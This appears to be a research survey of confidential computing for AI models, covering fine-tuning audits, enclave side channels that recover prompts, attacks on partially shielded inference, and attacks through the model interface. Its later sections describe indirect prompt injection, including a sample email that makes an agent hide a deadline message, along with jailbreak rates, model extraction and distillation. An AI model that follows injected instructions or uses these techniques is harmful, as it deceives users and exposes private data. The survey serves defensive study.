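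### Auditing fine-tuning without hiding the data

Some customers mainly want to know whether the company did the work they paid for. It could save money by skipping steps or using a cheaper base model, and a dishonest employee could add a backdoor. Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTUNE that lets customers check for this while the weights stay secret. It trains on ordinary GPUs and uses a CPU enclave only for the checks:

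1. The company publishes a hash of its base model before it knows which customers will use it. The customer hashes its own dataset.
2. The company divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. It saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes.
3. After the run, the customer chooses which blocks to check. The company can't predict the choice or change the hashes it has already sent.
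4. An enclave on the company's side loads each chosen block, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It tells the customer only whether the block passed.

The company calculates most of the hashes itself, but can't simply invent them. The values that leave one block enter the next, which links every block to the published base model and the customer's data.

If the customer checks a share π of the blocks at random and the company tampered with k of them, the chance of detection is

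P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

If the company replaces 10% of 2,048 examples and groups the replacements so that they affect only two blocks, a customer who checks 20% of the blocks has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of noticing. Jin and colleagues give these rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

| What the company does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
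|---|---|---|
| Skips 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10%, only where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Uses a different model for one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The 97.8% comes from the customer checking nearly all the blocks that take in data. The run has 128 steps, so there are only 16 such blocks, and the customer checks 13 or 14, which is ten per cent of all the blocks. Small changes to the weights are harder to catch, because the company can limit them to a single block.

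The recording slowed fine-tuning by 21% with a simple optimiser and by 33% with AdamW, which keeps more data in memory. The enclave then took about 48 seconds to check each block. Checking every block one after another would take about two hours for a run that lasted little more than a minute, though several enclaves could share the work.

Training an adapter was 16% slower and produced 115 GB of records for 2,048 examples. At that rate, one pass through the hospital's 5,000 notes would produce about 280 GB. These records include intermediate results calculated from the notes, so the company would have to protect them as carefully as the notes.

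AFTUNE can also check whether an answer came from the tuned model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this check made responses 4–14% slower and produced up to about 4 MB of records per request. Jin and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers for these checks, because rounding errors in the usual 16-bit format are large enough to hide some tampering.

One paper argues that training a large model entirely in an enclave is impractical. In its test, a small image model took 211 seconds to train in an enclave and 7 seconds on an ordinary GPU. But that enclave ran on a CPU with 16 GB of protected memory, so the result is weak evidence about confidential GPUs.

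The main difference for the hospital is that AFTUNE lets the company read all the notes, while a strict enclave hides them. An enclave also blocks tampering as it happens, whereas AFTUNE detects it afterwards and may miss it if the customer checks only some blocks. AFTUNE's advantage is that the company can train on any accelerator and needs only a CPU enclave for the checks. The two could work together, with an enclave hiding the notes and an audit record showing which data the software used.

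### Screening data that the company can't read

A company that offers fine-tuning needs to check for customers who want to remove its model's safeguards. Normally it can scan their training examples and have staff review suspicious ones. If an enclave hides the data from the company to protect private material such as patient notes, the company can't do either check, and it would not see a dataset of instructions for making weapons.

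One possible answer is to screen the data inside the enclave. Chrapek and colleagues mention checking a dataset's contents as a use for enclaves, although their paper is mainly about inference. The hospital and the company would approve a program that decrypts the notes, runs the company's filter and starts training only if the dataset passes. Attestation would show that the program was running, so the hospital couldn't skip the filter and the company wouldn't have to see the notes.

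Running the filter inside an enclave does not make it better at recognising harmful data. Disguised examples could still pass, as could poison that works only after someone mixes it with clean data. Harmless examples that happen to weaken the safeguards would also pass, because they contain nothing for the filter to detect.

The filter's mistakes are also harder to correct. Medical notes mention overdoses, suicide and dangerous drugs, so a filter could easily reject a legitimate dataset. On an ordinary service, an employee could read the rejected notes and overrule the filter. With an enclave, the hospital would have to show the company some of its notes or accept the rejection. The company also wouldn't see new kinds of attack, which it needs to see to improve the filter.

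The filter's results could also leak data. A single pass or fail for the whole dataset reveals very little. But if the company receives a separate result for each of 5,000 notes, a rigged filter could use them to send out 5,000 bits (625 bytes), which is enough for several patients' names and diagnoses.

The hospital could look for such tricks by reading the filter's code, but the company has good reason to keep it secret. A malicious customer with a copy could keep adjusting harmful data until it passed. An independent reviewer could inspect the filter instead, but both sides would have to trust the reviewer. The company would also need to limit how often a customer can resubmit a dataset, since each result helps an attacker learn what the filter accepts.

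The company can also test the tuned model inside the enclave before anyone uses it. The enclave could run the model on a set of dangerous questions and release the adapter to the serving software only if the model refuses enough of them. The company could encrypt the questions so that customers can't prepare for them. The test would catch many cases of lost safety training, whether deliberate or accidental, without showing the company the notes. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the model would refuse the test questions unless one of them contained the trigger.

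## What can an enclave hide from the operator of the machine during inference?

During inference, an enclave can hide the users' prompts and answers and the owner's weights from the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims, because a system can hide one and leave the other readable. Even if a system hides both, the operator can watch which parts of memory the enclave uses and how much encrypted data goes in and out. Researchers have reconstructed whole prompts from records of this memory use.

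### Two separate aims

A company that installs its model in a bank's data centre may only need to protect the weights. It can encrypt them so that only an enclave on the bank's server can decrypt them, and the bank can still read its own employees' prompts. A clinic that runs a freely downloadable model on a rented server doesn't need to hide the weights, but it can use an enclave to hide patients' details from the cloud company.

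A service can also protect its weights while exposing its customers' prompts. Suppose a lawyer types a question about a client's merger into a chat app. In an ordinary service, the app encrypts the question only as far as the provider's front end, the server that accepts requests from the internet. The front end decrypts the question, checks the lawyer's account, perhaps keeps a log, and forwards the question to the machine that runs the model. If that machine is an enclave, the weights may be safe, but whoever controls the front end can still read the question.

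In a confidential service, the front end forwards a message it can't read:

1. The app checks the enclave's attestation report and encrypts the question with the public key in it.
2. The front end checks the account and passes the message on. It can see who sent it, when, and how long it is.
3. The enclave decrypts the question, splits it into tokens on the CPU and sends them to the GPU.
4. The GPU calculates the answer, and the enclave encrypts it for the lawyer's app.

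The protection depends on whether the app actually checks the report. If the lawyer uses a web page instead, the provider sends the code for this check each time the page loads, and could replace it with code that skips the check.

Prompts can also leave the enclave later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a confidential service may also have to protect documents from storage, saved prompt caches and data from outside tools. If the model searches the web for news about the merger, the search company sees the query.

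A customer may also want to know what the software in the enclave does with a prompt, for example whether it saves a copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call checking this beneficial but optional. Without the check, the enclave can still keep out the company that runs the machines, but the customer has to trust the model's owner.

### What the services promise

Several large companies now offer confidential inference. They make similar promises, but outsiders can check some of them much more thoroughly than others.

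| Service | Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Nobody, including Apple, can read the requests | Apple publishes the software, and users' devices refuse servers whose software isn't in a public log |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google can't read the data its models process | A technical description and an outside review |
| Meta's Private Processing | Neither Meta nor the host can read the WhatsApp messages its AI features process | Two outside reviews, one of which found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the software image |
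| Cohere's Model Vault, encrypted tier | Neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read prompts or answers | Attestation reports now, with the source code to follow |

Apple, which announced its service in 2024, designs its own chips, servers and operating system. It locks down the whole server, while the other services isolate a virtual machine from its host. Users can check Apple's software against the public log, but they have to trust Apple about the hardware. With a service that uses Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chips, users split that trust between the chip maker and the provider.

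Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added its encrypted tier on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors combined with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Each customer gets a separate deployment at the same price as the ordinary version. Kerner links demand for such products to recent disputes about what data AI companies keep, citing reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

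Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that no one, including Cohere, can see customer data, and that every request returns an attestation report. Cohere registers the expected measurements with a checking service run by Intel, which compares them with the virtual machine's measurements at startup. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at startup. A report made at startup and attached to every answer would not show what happened between startup and the answer.

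Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's account of what the approved software does.

### Keeping weights from the customer

The Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard for model owners who distrust the customers running their models. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026. It lets the owner state where and under what conditions a customer's machine may decrypt the weights. OPAQUE's chief platform officer says existing products instead protect the customer from the model.

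Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a standard under which a key broker sends the model's key to the serving program only if attestation from the CPU meets the owner's conditions. The owner can also require attestation from the GPU that meets them.

The owner can withdraw permission later. The broker should then refuse to release the key again, but a running server already has the decrypted weights in its protected memory. It will lose access only if its software checks with the broker again and stops if permission has been withdrawn.

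OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration doesn't confirm this, because it runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests check that the code follows the rules, but they also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so they could all pass on a laptop without an enclave.

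Even on real hardware, the broker can't tell whether a valid signature comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites published research on physical attacks. The risk is especially relevant here because the standard is supposed to keep out the customer, who has the machine in its own building.

### Reading prompts from memory accesses

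Before a model processes a prompt, the tokenizer looks up each token's number in a table. The table for Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries. An enclave encrypts the table, but each entry stays at the same location in memory while the program runs, so anyone who can see which locations the tokenizer reads can work out the words in the prompt.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hostile operator can do this to a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. The attack needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access, and it never decrypts the enclave's memory.

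The hypervisor manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Intel lets it block a page temporarily, which is useful for tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another server. When the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses it and notifies the hypervisor. A hostile hypervisor can note the page, unblock it and let the program continue, building a list of pages in the order the program used them.

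The operator can find out which part of a page the program used by examining the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in 64-byte lines. TDX stops the operator from reading the enclave's data there, but a read attempt behaves differently if the enclave has just used that line. The researchers found four signals in all, three of them from the cache, and tested those three on a standard exercise in which the attacker works out part of an encryption key.

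| Signal | What the operator does | Smallest area it can single out | Success in the key exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Blocks pages and notes which one the enclave tries to use | 4,096 bytes | Helped the next two signals |
| Load+Probe | Times an attempt to read a line, or counts related processor events | 64 bytes | 99.4% with timing, 100% with event counts |
| TSX-Probe | Starts an operation that fails if the enclave has the line in its cache | 64 bytes | 100% |
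| MWAIT-Probe | Puts a processor core to sleep until the enclave uses the line | 64 bytes | 97.7% |

The virtual machine scatters the pages of the tokenizer's table around memory, so the operator has to find them before it can read prompts. To do this, it can send prompts of its own, as any user can. For example, it might send one prompt that repeats a word 10 times, a second that repeats the same word 20 times, and a third that repeats a different word 10 times. The page holding the first word gets twice as many visits during the second prompt as during the first, and none during the third. Finding one token on a page reveals where all the others on that page are, so the researchers had to locate only 2,175 tokens for Llama 3.2. This took about six hours, and an operator has to repeat it only when the serving program restarts.

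The operator can then follow other people's prompts. The table sorts its entries into groups and links the entries within each group in a chain. In the researchers' example, to find "Hello", the tokenizer goes to group 2,813, passes the entry for "PAINT" and stops at "Hello". The last entry it visits is normally the right token. The tokenizer also uses one particular other page after every lookup, so the operator can tell where one lookup ends and the next begins.

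The raw result contains many fragments, because the tokenizer tries out different ways to split the text. It also contains the complete prompt in order, and the researchers used another language model, GPT5-nano, to pick it out. They scored each result with

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to correct the recovered text) ÷ (length of the longer text)

where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one character. They tested 500 one-sentence questions, and then 500 invented personal profiles, for which they didn't use the second model. The tokenizer processed each prompt once.

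| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity for the questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles revealing all credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles revealing the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

A user would hardly notice the attack. Tokenizing a question while the operator watched took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 milliseconds for Gemma.

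The side channels worked on all three Intel processors in the study, the Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P. The researchers recovered prompts only on the 6736P, from 1-billion-parameter models running entirely on the CPU in a single-core virtual machine. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably produce a more confusing trace, and the study doesn't show how much harder the attack would be there.

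Confidential GPU mode is unlikely to prevent the leak, because the leak occurs during tokenization, which the CPU normally does before the GPU receives anything. Hornetz and colleagues argue this from how the software works and didn't attack a server with a GPU. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies often fine-tune public models without changing the vocabulary, so a secret model may still have a public vocabulary. A completely private vocabulary would block the attack in its present form.

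The chip makers don't treat this as a flaw they have to fix. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels of this type. AMD's notice *TDXRay* (May 2026) says the techniques are already known and outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. The four signals rely on features of Intel's chips, but other researchers have demonstrated related attacks on AMD's. Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025.

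### Fixing the tokenizer

Since the chip makers leave the problem to software developers, the quickest fix is to change the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama's tokenizer table in a data-oblivious map, a structure that makes every lookup look the same from outside. This made each lookup 53 to 369 times slower. They consider this acceptable because a lookup still takes only microseconds, much less time than the model takes to answer a short prompt. They took these measurements on a desktop processor, outside an enclave.

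In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider such maps impractical. In their tests, a better-tuned version made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and roughly tripled the average wait for the answer's first token. The two groups disagree partly because they have different prompts in mind. A few extra microseconds per lookup matter little for a one-line question but add up over a long document, and Hornetz and colleagues themselves say that long prompts need something more efficient.

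Lee and colleagues propose a faster method, which builds on an older technique called square-root ORAM:

1. The enclave shuffles the table into a secret order and adds some dummy entries.
2. It keeps the entries it has already fetched in a small private store, which it searches in full for every lookup.
3. If the token isn't in the store, the enclave fetches it from the shuffled table. If the token is there, the enclave fetches an unused dummy instead. The operator sees one new, random-looking position either way.
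4. When the dummies could run out, the enclave shuffles the table again.

Shuffling is slow, and the basic technique needs it after a number of lookups equal to the square root of the table's size, or about every 358 lookups for 128,256 entries. But a tokenizer never changes its table, so the enclave can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while it uses the others. It can also tokenize the next part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the previous part. Lee and colleagues report that, for long prompts, three of the four models they tested produced their first token as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer.

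Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would also hide its memory accesses from the operator, but Lee and colleagues found that this made it more than 600 times slower. Hornetz and colleagues also suggest hardware changes. Intel could let customers switch off page blocking, which many virtual machines don't need, or redesign the cache so that the operator's reads no longer interfere with the enclave's data. Until then, software in the virtual machine could watch for the unusually large number of page faults that the attack causes.

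A new tokenizer stops the leak only in the tokenizer. Any other program in the enclave whose memory accesses depend on private data, such as a search through a customer's documents, could leak that data in a similar way.

### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

An operator can learn something about a conversation without watching memory. Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its size or timing, and chat services often send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If each word travels in its own packet, "The test came back positive" produces pieces of 3, 5, 5, 5 and 9 characters, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit that pattern, but the possibilities narrow considerably when the answer runs to several paragraphs.

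In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained language models to guess an AI assistant's answers from the sizes of the encrypted packets that carried them. They inferred the topic of 55% of the answers and accurately reconstructed 29%. A service can prevent this form of the attack by sending several tokens together, but that doesn't remove every clue. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained programs to recognise questions about money laundering from the sizes and timing of the packets that carried the answers. For many of the 28 models they tested, the programs distinguished these conversations from others almost perfectly.

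Recognising one chosen topic is much easier than reading a conversation, but it may be enough for a government looking for dissidents. Both studies looked at ordinary encrypted connections, but an enclave doesn't change the result, because its answers still leave through the operator's network with the same sizes and timing. Anyone else who can watch the user's connection, such as an internet provider, can try the same attack.

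The service has to disguise the traffic itself. It can add random padding to each packet, send packets at regular intervals, or wait until the whole answer is ready before sending it, which users would find slower. For prompts, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping requests by length, so that the operator learns only each prompt's approximate length.

### Shielding part of a model

Many machines have an enclave on the CPU but no confidential GPU mode. Partial shielding is meant to protect a model on such machines by keeping a secret in the enclave while the ordinary GPU does most of the calculation. Early designs ran a few sensitive layers in the enclave and left the rest of the model readable. Newer designs disguise the weights the GPU uses, for example by shuffling their rows into an order stored only in the enclave.

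Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a serious flaw in a common version of this idea. Their main example is based on a design called TransLinkGuard. For an input *a* and a table of weights *W*, it works like this:

1. The enclave adds random noise *m* to *a*, shuffles the result to match the weights, and sends it to the GPU.
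2. The GPU multiplies it by the shuffled weights. The two shuffles cancel out, which gives *aW* + *mW*.
3. The enclave subtracts *mW* and is left with *aW*, the result the model needs.

The operator can see *a*, so without the noise she could compare *a* with the shuffled version and work out the secret order.

For fresh noise, however, the enclave has to calculate *mW* itself, and that is as much work as the multiplication it wanted to give to the GPU. For a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters, this would add more than two seconds per token. A faster version prepares a few noise vectors in advance, typically ten, and stores the product of each with *W*. For every request, it mixes them with new random multipliers:

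*m* = α₁*n*₁ + α₂*n*₂ + … + α₁₀*n*₁₀

The enclave gets *mW* by mixing the ten stored products in the same way, which takes very little time.

The mixture always consists of the same ten ingredients, even though it looks random. This lets an attacker work out how the enclave reorders the numbers, as a small example with one ingredient and three numbers shows. The attacker controls the machine, so she can send the enclave any input. She sends (0, 0, 0) and gets back (3, 6, 15), which is pure noise. She now knows that the noise is always a multiple of (1, 2, 5). Next she sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (2, 5, 10). This can only be noise of (2, 4, 10) plus a 1 in the second place, so the enclave moves the first number to the second place. Two more inputs reveal the rest of the order.

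The attack on the 8-billion-parameter model does the same with ten ingredients and 14,336 numbers. It takes 14,346 queries, ten to learn the noise and one for each number. Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6.2 minutes, compared with about 101 minutes for a layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. The attacker can then repeat this for each layer. At the same speed, the smaller model's 32 layers would take more than three hours, though using more processors could shorten this.

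Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol rather than a deployed product. The model they reconstructed got the same score as the original on a mathematics test. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the enclave.

Making the noise from more stored ingredients only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and an enclave with 128 MB of memory has room for at most about 56 ingredients per layer. Mixing a random selection of them each time doesn't help either. Generating fresh noise each time would prevent the attack, but in one test this increased the wait for the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187.

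The same shortcut undermines a system called Soter, which tries to detect tampering by the GPU. Its enclave mixes test questions with known answers into the GPU's work, but makes every test from ten prepared questions. An attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer those correctly and falsify everything else.

The attack works even if the enclave itself is perfectly secure. A confidential GPU avoids the problem because the operator never sees the inputs or handles disguised weights.

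### Talaria

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that uses masking to hide the prompts. The cloud company owns the model and runs it on ordinary GPUs, and each customer has a confidential virtual machine in the same cloud. The aim is to keep the prompts and answers from the company and the weights from the customer.

Talaria therefore divides every layer between the GPU and the virtual machine. The GPU does the multiplications that need the weights, and the virtual machine does everything else, including calculating which earlier tokens matter to the current one and choosing the next token. The virtual machine also holds the cache for the conversation.

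Before sending the data *E* to the GPU, the virtual machine adds a mask *M*. The GPU returns *EW* + *MW*, and the virtual machine subtracts *MW*. To make this fast, it builds each mask from a fixed table *B*, which the cloud company knows, and fresh secret numbers *P*:

*M* = *PB*, so *MW* = *P*(*BW*)

The company calculates *BW* once, and the virtual machine reuses it for every token.

Without protection, an attack that reconstructs text from a model's intermediate results recovered about 97.5% of the tokens in both prompts and answers. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens and 1.25% of answer tokens, and the model's output didn't change. An earlier design processed the prompt in the virtual machine but generated the answer in the cloud, and the attack still recovered 97.5% of the answer's tokens.

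These results probably make Talaria look safer than it is. Its masks are mixtures of the rows of *B*, much like the mixed noise in the designs that Saini and colleagues broke. The cloud company doesn't have to work out these rows, because it already has *B*. It could calculate a filter that removes every possible mask and leaves part of *E* visible. At the start of the first layer, *E* depends only on which token is in each position, so the company could apply the filter to every token in the vocabulary and look for matches.

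According to the paper's appendix, masks must not be confined to a small, publicly known set of directions, because an attacker could then filter them out. But *B* confines the masks in this way, because it has fewer rows than the data has dimensions. Huang and colleagues tested three existing attacks, none of which was built to use such a filter, so the low recovery rates don't show whether the masks would withstand an attack that does.

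Adding rows to *B* until the masks cover every direction would close this gap, but anyone with both *B* and *BW* could then calculate the weights exactly. The cloud company would have to rely on the virtual machine to keep *BW* from the customer. It already relies on the virtual machine to some extent, because a customer who read enough of the intermediate results there could work out the weights.

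Huang and colleagues assume that the cloud company follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, and they exclude side channels. A tokenizer in the virtual machine must still process the customer's prompt, and a hostile operator could try to infer the prompt from the tokenizer's memory accesses without attacking the masks.

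## Which attacks reach a deployed model through its own interface?

A deployed model has to answer requests, so an enclave has to process every request from an authorised user, even if it is an attack. Users can attack a model this way without access to the machine, and so can anyone who writes a web page or email that the model reads. An enclave can make these attacks harder to stop, because the provider can no longer scan prompts at its front end.

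### Prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that override the developer's. In an indirect one, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The model may follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the user. This is most dangerous in agents, which can send messages, change files or spend money.

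In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a public competition to measure how often indirect injection works. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows them, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

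To succeed, an attack usually had to cause harm and hide it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants don't seem to have run out of ideas.

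Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt than the participants, who could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. But real attackers can send the same email to many people. At a success rate of 0.5%, an email sent to 10,000 people would hijack about 50 of their assistants.

Anthropic tested newer models in July 2026 for the system card of Claude Opus 5 (a report on a model's safety tests). It used 28 new scenarios from Gray Swan and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If attempts were independent, a 3.1% chance would grow to about 38% after 15 attempts instead of 20.0%, so the successes must cluster in certain scenarios.

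A company that compares its own model with its rivals' has an interest in the result, which also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. In Anthropic's test, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, with attack success rates of 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna after 15 attempts. OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks put the models in the opposite order, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks.

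The results also depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red against other models that were learning to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting one product's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

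The measured success rate also depends on how researchers count successes. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of many models, the average rate was 19.6% when a language model was used to classify the results and 15.4% with a simpler automatic check.

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who improve their methods as they go. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before they answer.

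| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases a large claim on the last row. The zero failures in that row apply only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. These check incoming content for malicious instructions and separately block dangerous actions by the agent. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%.

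The safeguards have to read the incoming content and the agent's planned actions. In a confidential service, they can do this only inside the enclave or on the user's own device.

A successful prompt injection can also leak the data an enclave is meant to protect. If an agent can read private documents and visit websites, a hidden instruction can make it send the documents to an attacker's site. The enclave doesn't block this because the approved software is allowed to visit websites. A developer could restrict the agent to a short list of sites and build that rule into the attested software, but the agent would then be less useful for open-ended research.

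### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of some OpenAI production models. Zhou and colleagues report that this cost less than $20, and that Carlini's team estimated it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The attack targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

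*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is a list of *d* numbers that the rest of the network calculates, *W* is the layer's table of weights, and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *d* is only a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*.

Suppose *d* were 2. An attacker who collected the lists of scores for two different prompts would find that the scores for any third prompt were a weighted sum of the first two lists. She would learn that *d* is 2, and her two lists would contain the same information as the columns of *W*, but in different coordinates. The attack on a real model works the same way with thousands of lists.

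An ordinary chat service doesn't show these scores, so the attack relied on features for programmers that returned the probabilities of likely tokens or let the user raise a chosen token's score. Providers have since restricted these features. The attack recovered only the last layer of the network.

A competitor that only wants a model with similar abilities to a deployed one can train its own model on the deployed model's answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Chrapek and colleagues didn't consider extraction of a whole model a major threat in 2024 because it scales poorly to large models. That is a reasonable view of copying parameters, but distillation doesn't require copying them.

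Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use |
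| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A developer can train a model on these explanations to teach it how to solve a problem as well as the answer. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

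These are Anthropic's own figures, and it hasn't published the records behind them. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had yet responded publicly. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) writes that Anthropic accused the companies of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's post cites only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

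Anthropic doesn't show how much the copying improved the other companies' models. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models trained this way mostly learned the original model's style and gained little knowledge or ability. Someone who collects millions of worked solutions to coding problems may gain more, but the number of exchanges doesn't prove that they do.

An enclave can't prevent either kind of extraction. The attacker uses only the answers, which the enclave has to return, and does the copying on her own computers.

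### Recovering training data

Training-data extraction means finding a prompt that makes a model repeat part of its training data word for word. Zhou and colleagues report that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise a passage if it appears many times in the data. Training a model to behave as a helpful assistant doesn't remove what it has memorised. One attack made ChatGPT depart from its usual way of answering and repeat training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. This result is for an older version, and the rate for current models could be quite different.

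In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. For example, an insurer with a patient's record might want to know whether it was in a dataset of people with a certain disease. A model usually gives higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text. The attacker can therefore make copies of the record with a few words changed and compare their probabilities with the original's. If the original's is much higher, the developer may have trained on it.

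Membership inference barely beats guessing on pre-training data. Many tests in the studies that seemed to show better results compared texts that differed in more than whether the model was trained on them. If all the training texts are from 2020 and all the others from 2023, a program can tell them apart by date without learning anything about the model. None of the membership studies that Zhou and colleagues list in their review of attacks tested a production service.

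A safeguard can itself reveal whether a particular text was in the training data. Suppose a service blocks any answer that copies a passage from that data. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a passage she supplies, and if the filter blocks the answer, she learns that the model was trained on it. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that output filters and the removal of duplicates from training data can both undermine privacy guarantees that hold for the model alone.

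An enclave stops none of these attacks, because the information leaves in a normal answer.

### Misuse by users

Some users try to get a model to help with something its developer forbids. They often rephrase a refused request, present it as fiction or break it into harmless-looking parts.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the longer attacks succeeded between about 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Against GPT-5.4, single prompts had a low single-digit success rate, while the longer attacks succeeded nearly 25% of the time. Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than single prompts, so a model's score on one test doesn't predict its score on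 the other.

The rate also depends on the model's settings. The 88% was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode off, and turning it on roughly halved the rate. A customer who checks an attestation report may learn which model is running, but will learn about a setting like this only if the software also measures its settings.

An enclave has no effect on whether a model refuses a request. It does affect whether the provider finds out what the user asked.

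### Bugs in the serving software

A program called an inference server receives the requests sent to a model, decides which to process together, manages the cache and returns the answers. In a confidential service, this program runs inside the enclave and handles all users' prompts in readable form. If it has a bug, an attacker may be able to reach those prompts with an ordinary request.

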